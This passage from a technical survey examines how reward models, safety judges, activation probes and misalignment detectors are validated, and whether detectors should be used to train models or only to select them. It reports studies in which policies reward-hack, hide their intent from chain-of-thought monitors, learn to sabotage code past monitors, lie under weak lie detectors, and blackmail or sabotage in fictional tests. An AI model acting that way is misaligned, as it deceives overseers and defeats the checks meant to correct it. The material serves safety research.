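*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trained reward models for the worst case over all distributions within a set distance of the training data, without defining groups. Accuracy on RewardBench improved as the distance increased to 0.2, which allows up to 20% of the probability to move, and then declined. This is a small shift compared with the effect of optimisation, since choosing the better of two outputs moves 25% of the probability and best-of-64 moves 92%.

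### Validation data organised by kind of failure

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one designed to fool a reward model. The pairs cover 13 kinds of failure, including invented legal sources, missing steps in an argument and the removal of necessary caveats. Lawyers drafted or revised the good legal responses, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a single flaw, keeping its length and structure.

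All eight reward models they tested had a clear weakness that the average hid. The table shows four of them.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy on one kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| InternLM2-reward 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% |

Selecting models by their worst-group score would reverse the ranking within both the first and the second pair. The reversal between GRM and InternLM2 is well supported, since GRM scored the response without its caveats higher in 55 of 70 cases. The 5-point difference between the two Skywork models is within the margin of error, because each low score comes from fewer than 70 response pairs.

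The benchmark is split so that it can be used for repairs as well as measurement. Liu, Bo and colleagues divided the 784 legal and professional pairs into 157 for training, 79 for development and 548 for testing, with every kind of failure in each split. They kept the other 419 pairs, which cover five general kinds of failure, for testing only.

HARVE repairs a reward model by editing the vector $w$ that turns the model's last hidden state $h$ into a score, $r = w^\top h$. For each of the three or four kinds of failure on which the model did worst in the training data, HARVE averages the difference in hidden state between the flawed and the good response over the pairs the model ranked wrongly. Each average gives a direction, and HARVE subtracts from $w$ a multiple of the part of $w$ that lies along these directions. The development pairs help to set the multiple.

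On test pairs, accuracy on the targeted kinds of failure rose by 21.1 points on average, 13.7 points more than with the better of two fine-tuning baselines. In the separate test groups, accuracy over all the untargeted kinds fell for three of the eight reward models, by up to 1.9 points. Among the kinds reserved for testing, accuracy on off-topic answers rose for six models, but accuracy on polished answers with errors fell for four, by up to 4.7 points.

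A similar loss occurred on the separate benchmark RM-Bench, where GRM's accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9% even though its average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. RM-Bench results also influenced the choice of multiple, so they are weaker evidence than the test pairs. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train or select policies with the edited reward models, so it is unknown whether the repairs would persist under optimisation.

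### Matching the method to the shift

The methods differ in the labels they require and in the changes they can handle.

| Method | Labels needed | Shift it corrects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Existing labels, plus output probabilities or score quantiles | A known change in how often existing kinds of output occur | A few outputs carry most of the weight, and missing outputs carry none |
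| Stratified sampling by score | New labels, mostly on high-scoring outputs | Selection by the judge's score | It misses defects rarer than the top stratum can show, and training can change the outputs within a stratum |
| Worst-group selection | Enough labelled examples from every group | Any change in the mixture of known groups | Small groups give noisy results, and unknown groups have no score |
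| Group DRO | Group labels on training data as well | Any change in the mixture of known groups | The model can memorise small groups |

Identifying the groups is often the hardest part. Even *ProME* (2026), which trains without group labels, assumes the validation set has them for model selection. When developers already know a judge's likely errors, exposure can help them decide which patterns to treat as separate groups.

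The examples within a group can also change. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's proposed method on the original data, but its accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the examples within the minority group changed. A policy could cause the same problem by learning a new version of a known trick.

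Safety detectors may also need separate calibration for each group. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) found that the typical score of harmless inputs varied about tenfold between clusters, so a single threshold would give the clusters very different false-alarm rates. One of its labelled sets held 1% of the unsafe examples and half of the safe ones, so the paper weighted each unsafe example by 100 and each safe one by 2.

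For best-of-n, a developer can also combine stratification with worst-group selection by labelling high-scoring outputs within each known kind of failure. Labelling 150 such outputs in each of ten groups, or 1,500 in total, would measure a 10% error rate in any one group to within about 5 points.

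## Checking a judge again during and after training

A validation score measures one judge on one set of examples, and three kinds of change can make it out of date. Training moves the policy towards outputs unlike those in the set. Developers may replace the judge with a new version. They may also fine-tune or compress the model that an activation probe reads, which changes the hidden states while the probe stays the same.

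The first change matters even if nobody optimises against the judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges fine-tuned on responses from current models had difficulty with responses from later models, and relatively little with responses from older ones.

### Four stages of checks

Lee and colleagues designed a protocol for rechecking safety judges such as Jev. If $p$ is the judge's harm probability, its confidence is $c = \max(p, 1-p)$, and the gate can send responses with confidence below a threshold $\tau$ to a stronger judge. A harmful response that the judge passes with confidence of at least $\tau$ is a confident miss, and the stronger judge never sees it. The protocol has four stages:

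1. Before training, the developer fixes the wording of the judge's question and picks the smallest $\tau$ at which its confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples.
2. The developer runs the judge on a larger set of human-labelled responses to find out whether its confident errors are misses or false alarms.
3. During reinforcement learning, reference judges that play no part in the reward measure how much harm the judge confidently passes, early and late in the run.
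4. People label a sample of outputs from the end of the run.

For Jev, the first stage gave a threshold of 0.93, so responses with a harm probability of 0.07 or less pass without review by the stronger judge. The second stage found 30 confident misses among 267 harmful responses, and no confident false alarms. Other guard classifiers would not have reliably caught these responses. WildGuard confidently missed 16 of the 30 and Llama-Guard-3 missed 15, compared with about 3 if their errors had been independent of Jev's. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have cut confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but it would have sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge.

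Jev's supplier then released a new version. Choosing the threshold again on the same 100 examples would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of validation noise in one or two examples. Responses with a harm probability between 0.07 and 0.14 would then have passed unchecked, even though the two versions agreed on 98.2–99.3% of verdicts. Even if all 100 examples were above the threshold, a measured accuracy of 96% would have a 95% interval from about 90% to 98%. The protocol therefore keeps the old threshold as long as it still meets the 95% rule, which it did with the new version, at 97.3%.

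A version update also requires repeating the second stage, and the third on runs that train with the new version. A different judge requires all four stages. For the second stage, rescoring 4,324 responses with the new Jev cost $0.14 and found 29 confident misses.

### The share and the amount of passed harm

The third stage uses two measures. Among $N$ responses to harmful prompts, let $H$ be the number that a reference judge calls harmful and $M$ the number of those that the training judge confidently passes. The gate-pass rate (GPR) is the share of harm that gets through, and the passed-harm rate (PHR) is the amount:

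$$\text{GPR} = \frac{M}{H}, \qquad \text{PHR} = \frac{M}{N} = \text{GPR} \times \frac{H}{N}.$$

The share can rise while the amount falls if training removes other harm faster. The table shows approximate counts per 10,000 responses to harmful prompts, converted from the published rates for three runs with Llama-3.1-8B. It compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

| Reward | Reference judge | Harmful | Confidently passed | Share passed |
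|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | Qwen3Guard | 1,030 → 300 | 148 → 54 | 14% → 18% |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | Qwen3Guard | 1,950 → 1,240 | 200 → 374 | 10% → 30% |
| WildGuard's probability | gpt-oss | 980 → 305 | 95 → 201 | 10% → 66% |

In the first run, confidently passed harm fell by 64% and all other harm by 72%. Lee and colleagues call this "concentration", because total harm falls but the judge confidently passes a larger share of what remains. In the other two runs, total harm also fell, but the amount that the judge confidently passed roughly doubled. They call a significant rise in this amount "escape". A run passes the third stage only if the whole 95% interval for the change in this amount is below zero. If the interval includes zero, the decision depends on the human audit.

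Eleven training runs used Jev's probability as the reward on harmful prompts, with two policies and two versions of the judge. With Qwen3Guard as the reference, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11. Seven runs passed outright and four needed an audit. The share rose in most of the runs, so a developer who tracked only the share would have rejected a reward that was working.

Passed harm rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, in the two Llama runs with the yes-or-no reward, which gave 1 to responses with a harm probability below 0.5 and 0 to the rest. Attacks from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, succeeded less often than before training (about 16% of the time, down from 29%), so someone checking only the benchmark would have approved this reward. The cause of the rise is uncertain. With the yes-or-no reward, 92% of groups had identical rewards for every response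 and so provided no training signal, compared with 70–75% with the probability-based reward. The rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where the second reference judge found no significant change. Lee and colleagues did not test this reward on their other policy.

The WildGuard result shows why one reference judge is not enough. The amount of passed harm stayed flat in both runs when measured with Qwen3Guard, but rose in both when measured with gpt-oss, significantly in one. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

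Checking only the final policy can also miss problems that appear earlier in training. In one run that used yes-or-no verdicts from gpt-4o-mini as the reward, HarmBench attacks succeeded 73% of the time at step 100, 2% at step 200 and 8% at step 300.

### What the human audit changed

Two annotators labelled 200 outputs from the last 50 steps of two runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of these (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). The reference judges had therefore overstated how much harm Jev passed seven- to ninefold.

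The audit does not show whether passed harm really fell, because it has no early outputs for comparison. In these two runs, the measured amount of passed harm fell by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. If the share of Qwen3Guard's flags that people agree with had risen by the same factor during training, the true amount would not have changed.

In the whole audit, people labelled as harmful ten responses that the judge had confidently passed. The stronger judge used for uncertain cases, gpt-4o-mini, caught none of them. The newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, and it was the same response. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, since a judge that catches a quarter of such responses would miss all ten about 6% of the time. The annotators also agreed poorly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and none of the ten was labelled harmful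 by both. Some of the judges' apparent shared errors may therefore be borderline cases on which people also disagree.

### When a new version replaces the judge

The two versions of Jev were unusually similar. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared an earlier and a later version of both Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of the same research papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points between versions, while rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. An acceptance threshold set on the older version would not have worked for the newer one.

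Newer judges are not always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had consecutive versions of three open models score a fixed pool of research proposals, and describe three kinds of change that need different responses:

| Change | What happens to the scores | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | They all move up or down, and the order stays the same | Recalibrate on labelled examples |
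| Order | Some outputs change places | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | Most outputs get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. The difference was mostly a constant shift in scores, but 37% of the proposals in the top 30% also changed, compared with 25% when the same version was run twice. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it wrote specific comments on each one. Such a judge would provide almost no training signal as a reward for GRPO.

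About 200 calls on 48 fixed proposals were enough to tell the three kinds apart. Zhang and Yang set the cut-offs after seeing most of their data, but the same cut-offs then gave sensible diagnoses for two further pairs of models. The failures also depended on the task, since Mistral-Small 3.2 could still tell good code reviews from bad ones. A new judge should therefore be tested on the kind of output it will grade.

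### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. In iterated training, they collect comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, train a new reward model and optimise the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what to carry over from one round to the next. In each of four rounds, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Most configurations used eight random seeds.

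With one round, the gold reward rose at first but fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. With four rounds, each restarting from the initial policy, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every design.

Keeping all the old comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training only on the newest comparisons, or on a mixed sample of the same size, helped less. The full collection was up to four times larger, so its advantage may come as much from the amount of data as from the variety of policies that produced it.

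Carrying over old reward models helped less than keeping all the data. With the smaller proxies, averaging the scores or the parameters of all the reward models so far was little better than using only the newest one. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores did almost as well as keeping all the data.

Runs that continued from the last policy could not recover once that policy had overoptimised, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the initial policy each time was the most reliable choice, although it discards earlier progress. Runs that started partway between the old starting point and the last policy improved steadily on average, but the worst of them did not recover.

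These rounds need not settle down. Let $D(\phi)$ be the distribution of outputs from a policy optimised against a reward model with parameters $\phi$. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs it gives rise to returns the same model:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big].$$

The known proof of convergence requires that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO can turn a small change in reward into a very different policy, so the proof does not apply.

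Validation data also become outdated within a round. In every round, as the policy moved away from the outputs used in the latest comparisons, the proxy's score distribution again drifted away from the gold model's. This measure compares only overall distributions, so two reward models could match on it and still score individual outputs differently.

### Updating the reward model at every step

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every policy step. R2M adds a module that extracts information from the policy's hidden states for the same text and mixes it into the reward model's last hidden state, with a weight that grows during training. Each update changes only this module and the scoring head, which produces the reward, so it adds little computation.

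With RLOO training, R2M raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 30.2% to 38.2%, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 26.0% to 31.2%. Llama's win rate reached only 31.8% when the scoring head was updated without the hidden states, so most of its gain depended on the hidden states. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with the other.

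R2M uses no new labels, which is its main weakness as a defence against exploitation. For each prompt, it treats the reward model's highest-scoring response as preferred and its lowest-scoring response as rejected. If the reward model overrates a trick, a response that uses the trick is likely to be labelled preferred, and the update can strengthen the error. The held-out comparisons came from a standard dataset, so the higher accuracy does not show that the reward model got better at recognising the policy's own exploits. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a similar method that leaves out responses with ambiguous scores, but this would not exclude a confidently overrated response.

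If a reward model changes at every training step, its validation score goes out of date just as often. With R2M, the same text can receive a different reward later in training because the policy's hidden states have changed. Developers would therefore have to rescore a labelled set at intervals, using the current policy and reward model.

### When the monitored model changes

An activation probe can fail when the model it monitors is updated, even if the inputs stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, updated the models in up to 12 ways and retested the unchanged probes. Some updates quantised the model, storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. The table shows how often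 AUROC fell by at least 0.05 and how often it ended below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

| Update | Tests | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 1,440 | 43% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 54% | 13.75% |

The 2,520 tests reuse the same two models and four monitoring tasks, so they are far from independent. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was usually still there, but in a form that the old probes classified less accurately.

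Duan therefore recommends revalidating probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantisation. Developers can often repair a stale probe without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 stale cases, where a repair meant recovering half of the lost AUROC or reaching an AUROC above 0.70.

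However, AUROC is too weak a test for a probe with a fixed threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* examined 18 cases in which a published model replaced an earlier one. None of the probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria, since AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. But the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases, and in the worst it rose from 1% to 15%. In another case, the probe's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, adding 1.3 standard deviations to every score raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15% but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the scores stay in the same order.

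Resetting the probe's threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases tested, while mapping the hidden states back often did not. The reset requires no new labels, so developers can do it after every update, but it does not restore lost detection. They also need stored examples of real harm to measure how much the updated probe misses.

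### Adding exploited outputs to the validation set

When a policy exploits an error in the judge, developers can label examples of the exploit and add them to the validation set. Scores from before and after the addition are then not comparable. Suppose a judge is right on 94% of 900 original examples and 40% of 100 exploited ones. Its score drops to 88.6% on the enlarged set, although the judge has not changed. If a revised judge is right on 93% of the original examples and 90% of the exploited ones, it scores 92.7%, which is below the old judge's 94% on the original set but above its 88.6% on the enlarged one. Developers can avoid this confusion by reporting accuracy on the original and added examples separately.

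The larger drawback is that once developers have used the exploited outputs to help choose the revised judge, they can't use those outputs to get an unbiased measurement of it. They need new labelled outputs that influenced no decision. They can reduce the labelling by moving each round's test set into the next round's validation set, so that every label is used twice and each round needs only one new set.

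Near-copies of an exploit should all go into the same set. If some rewordings of an exploit are in the validation set and others are in the test set, a judge that has only learned to reject similar wording will pass the test. Testing on kinds of exploit that were kept entirely out of the validation set is a better check of whether the repair generalises.

Even then, the old policy's exploits are weak evidence of what the next policy will find, because a policy may switch to another exploit, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The new test set should therefore include outputs from a policy trained against the revised judge, which requires another training run. At the scale of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a run takes about six hours on one GPU and costs roughly $2 in calls to the judge, so human labelling may well be the larger expense.

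## Using a misalignment detector to select models or to train them

A misalignment detector is a test that estimates whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers can run it after training and reject the models that fail, or they can add its score to the reward so that models learn to pass. MacDermott argued in March 2025 that using the detector to reject models is a good idea but using it to train them is doomed, and illustrated the difference with a short calculation.

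### The argument for selection

Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 1,000 models, each with a randomly chosen idea, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Another 90 passes come from the 900 misaligned models, so half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

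$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1.$$

The first fraction on the right is the test's likelihood ratio, which is 9 here. 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train about 5.6 models on average to get one that passes.

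If the developer instead penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects misaligned models to shift to nearby versions that pass. Nearly every model would then pass, and only about 10% would be aligned. The 10% figure depends on a guess about how gradient descent behaves, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

Using a misalignment detector to select models is like looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence, an approach that will probably work. Using the detector to train models is more like advertising a large prize for the translation, which will go to whoever looks it up first, whether or not they speak French.

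The benefit of selection depends heavily on the detectors and on the share of ideas that work:

| Ideas that work | Test | Aligned, of models that pass | Models trained per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One detector, as above | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | Two detectors with independent errors | 90% | 11.1 |
| 10% | Two detectors whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 | 67% | 7.9 |
| 10% | Two detectors that fail on the same models | 50% | 5.6 |
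| 1% | One detector, as above | 8% | 9.3 |
| 1% | One that passes 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned models | 2% | 2.2 |

A correlation of 0.4 is about the average among the nine language-model judges above, so a second detector may add much less than the independent case suggests. The last row has a likelihood ratio of 2, and MacDermott accepts that selection achieves little in such a case. MacDermott was responding to the view that a developer who detects misalignment has only two options, to stop or to train against the detector.

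### Shared failures and searches for a high score

The calculation assumes that ideas succeed or fail independently, but ideas from one research community probably tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy, in which case half of all ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard, in which case none do. A random idea still works 10% of the time, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned.

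However, a developer who keeps retraining will eventually get a model that passes, even if no idea works. The model that finally passes is aligned only 18% of the time. Each failure is evidence that alignment is hard, so a model that passes on the sixth attempt has only a 6% chance of being aligned. If the developer gives up after three failures, 40% of accepted models are aligned, but the developer ends up without a model 61% of the time.

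Developers also tend to keep the model with the highest score instead of the first one that passes. Suppose 5 of 50 models are aligned, and detector scores follow normal distributions with the same pass rates as before. If the scores of aligned and misaligned models have the same spread, the top scorer is aligned about 97% of the time. If the misaligned models' scores are three times as spread out as the aligned models', the top scorer is aligned 44% of the time. The same effect makes best-of-n fail when a judge's errors vary more on wrong answers.

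In practice, developers also use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied an intensive search of this kind in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce one problem, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small language model. The agents saw how earlier methods had scored on three to five benchmarks and tried to beat them. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that did nothing on one benchmark scored zero however much it helped on the others.

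On all ten problems, the leading method after roughly 150 had been scored also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Searches that used only one benchmark did not generalise this way. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it a validation set, and kept an automated audit called Petri as the final test. In that audit, the chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every problem and conversation length.

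This is encouraging evidence that adaptive selection can work if the benchmarks are varied. But an untrained model is easy to beat. Benchmarks could also already measure these problems, so we can infer little from the results about a model that hides its goals.

### The case for training on some detectors

One reply to MacDermott uses the same rule to reach a less one-sided conclusion. Training on a detector lowers its likelihood ratio, because more misaligned models pass, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned. Training is better than selection if it raises the odds of alignment by a larger factor than it lowers the likelihood ratio. In the example, even training that made the test uninformative would beat selection if it raised the aligned share from 10% to more than 50%, and it would need one training run instead of 5.6.

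The strongest reason to expect such a rise is that a model may be easier to influence early in training. A weak model may be unable to fake a good result, and if its values tend to persist once formed, early pressure to pass could make it aligned. The distance between passing and failing models at the end of training would then matter much less. This is plausible, but the reply includes no experiment to support it.

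The reply also suggests using the detector on disposable runs to learn which ideas work. If each idea always gives the same result and the detector's errors vary independently between runs, an idea whose models pass three times out of three has a 99% chance of being good. Repeat runs add no information if the detector makes the same mistake on every model an idea produces.

Existing training objectives also complicate the comparison, because human raters and language-model judges already reward answers that look honest and harmless. A misaligned model may therefore have learned to pass similar tests before anyone adds the detector to the reward. If 30% of misaligned models passed the detector instead of 10%, a quarter of the selected models would be aligned instead of half.

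*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (Subramani, 2026) argues that, since all alignment training uses imperfect measures of good behaviour, developers should train on some strong and varied measures and keep others for evaluation. CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The essay cites an Anthropic experiment that trained a model to sabotage code. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past either a monitor of its outputs or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both at once.

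A second experiment added a lie detector to preference training. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time. More sensitive detectors, a strong KL penalty or DPO brought the lying rate below 25%. Subramani also prefers targeted training to simple penalties. A developer could work out which general principle a detected case violates, then teach the model that principle.

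Two researchers objected in comments that developers need a detector they have kept out of training. Daniel Kokotajlo wanted developers to have at least one test that they never train on, and to avoid training on anything remotely similar. Bronson Schoen pointed out that if a detector used in training stops finding misbehaviour, the obvious explanation is that the model now hides it. Schoen also expects developers to assume that a useful technique is safe until someone proves otherwise.

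Subramani agrees that keeping some detectors out of training may be very important, but thinks training on all of them could be acceptable if they are diverse enough. This is the weakest part of the essay's argument, because without a held-out detector nobody could tell whether the training had worked.

### Penalties and screening during reinforcement learning

Reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward through a flaw in the task, is easier to study than hidden misalignment because researchers can build tasks where they know when it happens. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on three such tasks, with ten random seeds for each setup. The policy could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the tests for programming problems, agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses, or inventing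 details in biographies.

The monitors were an activation probe and a prompted judge, Qwen3 235B. When either one simply triggered a penalty on the programming task, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better at 70% and 90% accuracy, even though the real monitors were at least as accurate before training. This fits the earlier finding that policies cannot learn to exploit random errors.

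A monitor also has to make honest work pay better than hacking. On this task, code that ran earned 0.5 points, passing the tests earned another 3, and each flag cost 3. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. With a 90% accurate monitor, the expected rewards are

$$\text{hacking: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

At 70% accuracy, hacking would earn 1.4 and honest work 0.65. They would earn the same at about 83% accuracy. A higher success rate on the task lowers this threshold, which may partly explain why easier problems helped. Without a monitor, 60% of runs hacked on easy problems and all runs hacked on hard ones.

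Wong and colleagues varied how strongly the monitor affected the reward. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more, but when the monitor was a probe, they also changed the policy's hidden states more, in ways that lowered the probe's scores. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs ended with a policy that returned only incorrect answers.

They also tried screening, which removes flagged outputs from training instead of penalising them. This prevented the changes in hidden states, but the policy still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening selects among outputs, so an undetected hack keeps its full reward and can still spread if its exposure is high enough. For judges, screening was no better than a penalty.

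The researchers then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, used easier training examples, and either chose a stronger judge or used the probe for screening instead of penalties. The table compares the results with those of unmonitored training.

| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | No reduction in hacking | Down 22.4 points |
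| Medical advice | Judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

Training against a monitor therefore does not always fail, although no method in the study removed reward hacking without reducing performance. Selection would have failed on the hard programming problems, because every unmonitored run hacked and there was no honest model to select. On the easy problems, 40% of runs stayed honest. A detector with MacDermott's error rates would raise that share to 86% among the models that passed, and it would take about 2.4 runs to get each pass.

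These results come from one small model and kinds of hacking the researchers already knew about. The researchers could confirm each success with correct labels, which developers don't have for intentional misalignment.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also use up a test without putting its score in the reward, by training on examples that resemble it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. They then fine-tuned it on several sets of example answers:

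| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situations, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with the model also explaining its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on similar situations did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Training on the advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises, gave the best overall result on that audit. A developer looking only at the original test would have seen no difference between the last two rows.

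A production model showed a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included situations like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training examples.

The researchers compared many versions of their data on the original test, so that test probably served as a validation set for the advice examples too. The audit is better evidence, although it was an older version and covers a limited range of behaviour. The study supports Subramani's preference for teaching principles, but it does not show what would happen if reinforcement learning rewarded a model for passing a detector.

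### Measuring the damage to other detectors

A held-out detector is useful only if it still works after training against another detector. Arike (2026) points out in *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* that detectors can be related in two ways. They may miss the same misbehaviour, or they may both get worse when a policy trains against one of them. The calculation for two detectors covers only misbehaviour that both miss.

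The second kind of relation has already appeared in several experiments. Wong and colleagues found that training a policy against Qwen3 235B reduced that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30–34%. The figures come from three seeds and have wide intervals, but all three drops were statistically significant. Using a different language model as the held-out judge therefore gave little protection.

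*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a policy for passing a chain-of-thought monitor helped at first, but that with too much optimisation the policy kept cheating and hid its intent. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) showed that training against a monitor that sees only the outputs can have a similar effect, so chain-of-thought monitors may become less reliable even if developers never train on them.

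Grading a model's reasoning during training does not necessarily make that reasoning less useful to monitors. OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training, and OpenAI's measure of how well monitors could use that reasoning stayed fairly constant, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

Yudelson (2026), in *Held-out Monitors Sometimes Degrade, Even When Not Trained Against*, measured such effects directly. Yudelson trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where it could cheat, using the reward

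$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, P_{\text{monitor}},$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for passing the visible test, $P_{\text{monitor}}$ is one detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Each run used one of six detectors: a weak and a strong language model, each with and without access to the reasoning, and two probes. All six then scored the policy's outputs. Control runs with no penalty showed how much the detectors got worse anyway.

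Training against a probe made all the language-model detectors worse at separating cheating from honest work, while training against a strong language model seemed to make most of the other detectors better at it. In one run against a weak detector, a strong detector's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810 because honest answers had started to look suspicious too. More often, a held-out detector could still separate the two groups but scored cheating lower than before, so its threshold needed resetting.

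With one model, one task and few runs, the individual effects are uncertain. A fuller experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose tasks on which researchers can verify misbehaviour without using any of the detectors, and fix each detector's threshold before training.
2. Train several policies against each detector alone, and several against none.
3. At regular checkpoints, run every detector on fresh outputs and compare its verdicts with the verified labels.
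4. For each pair of detectors, calculate how far training on the first changes the second's AUROC and its catch rate at the old threshold, then subtract the change in the control runs.
5. Reset the thresholds and retrain the probes to find out how much of the loss is recoverable.
6. In a separate set of runs, use the same detectors only to reject finished models, with the same total computing budget.

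The control runs are needed because ordinary reinforcement learning can also damage a detector. In an experiment Arike describes, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 with no detector in the reward, although a new probe trained for that task still scored 1.00. The last step would test MacDermott's claim directly, which neither Wong and colleagues nor Yudelson did.

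Yudelson suggests a more practical measure for future work, the rate at which a held-out detector would miss a cheating policy at the end of training. Showing that this rate is below 5% would take 59 runs without a miss for each pair of detectors, by the formula used earlier for false alarms.
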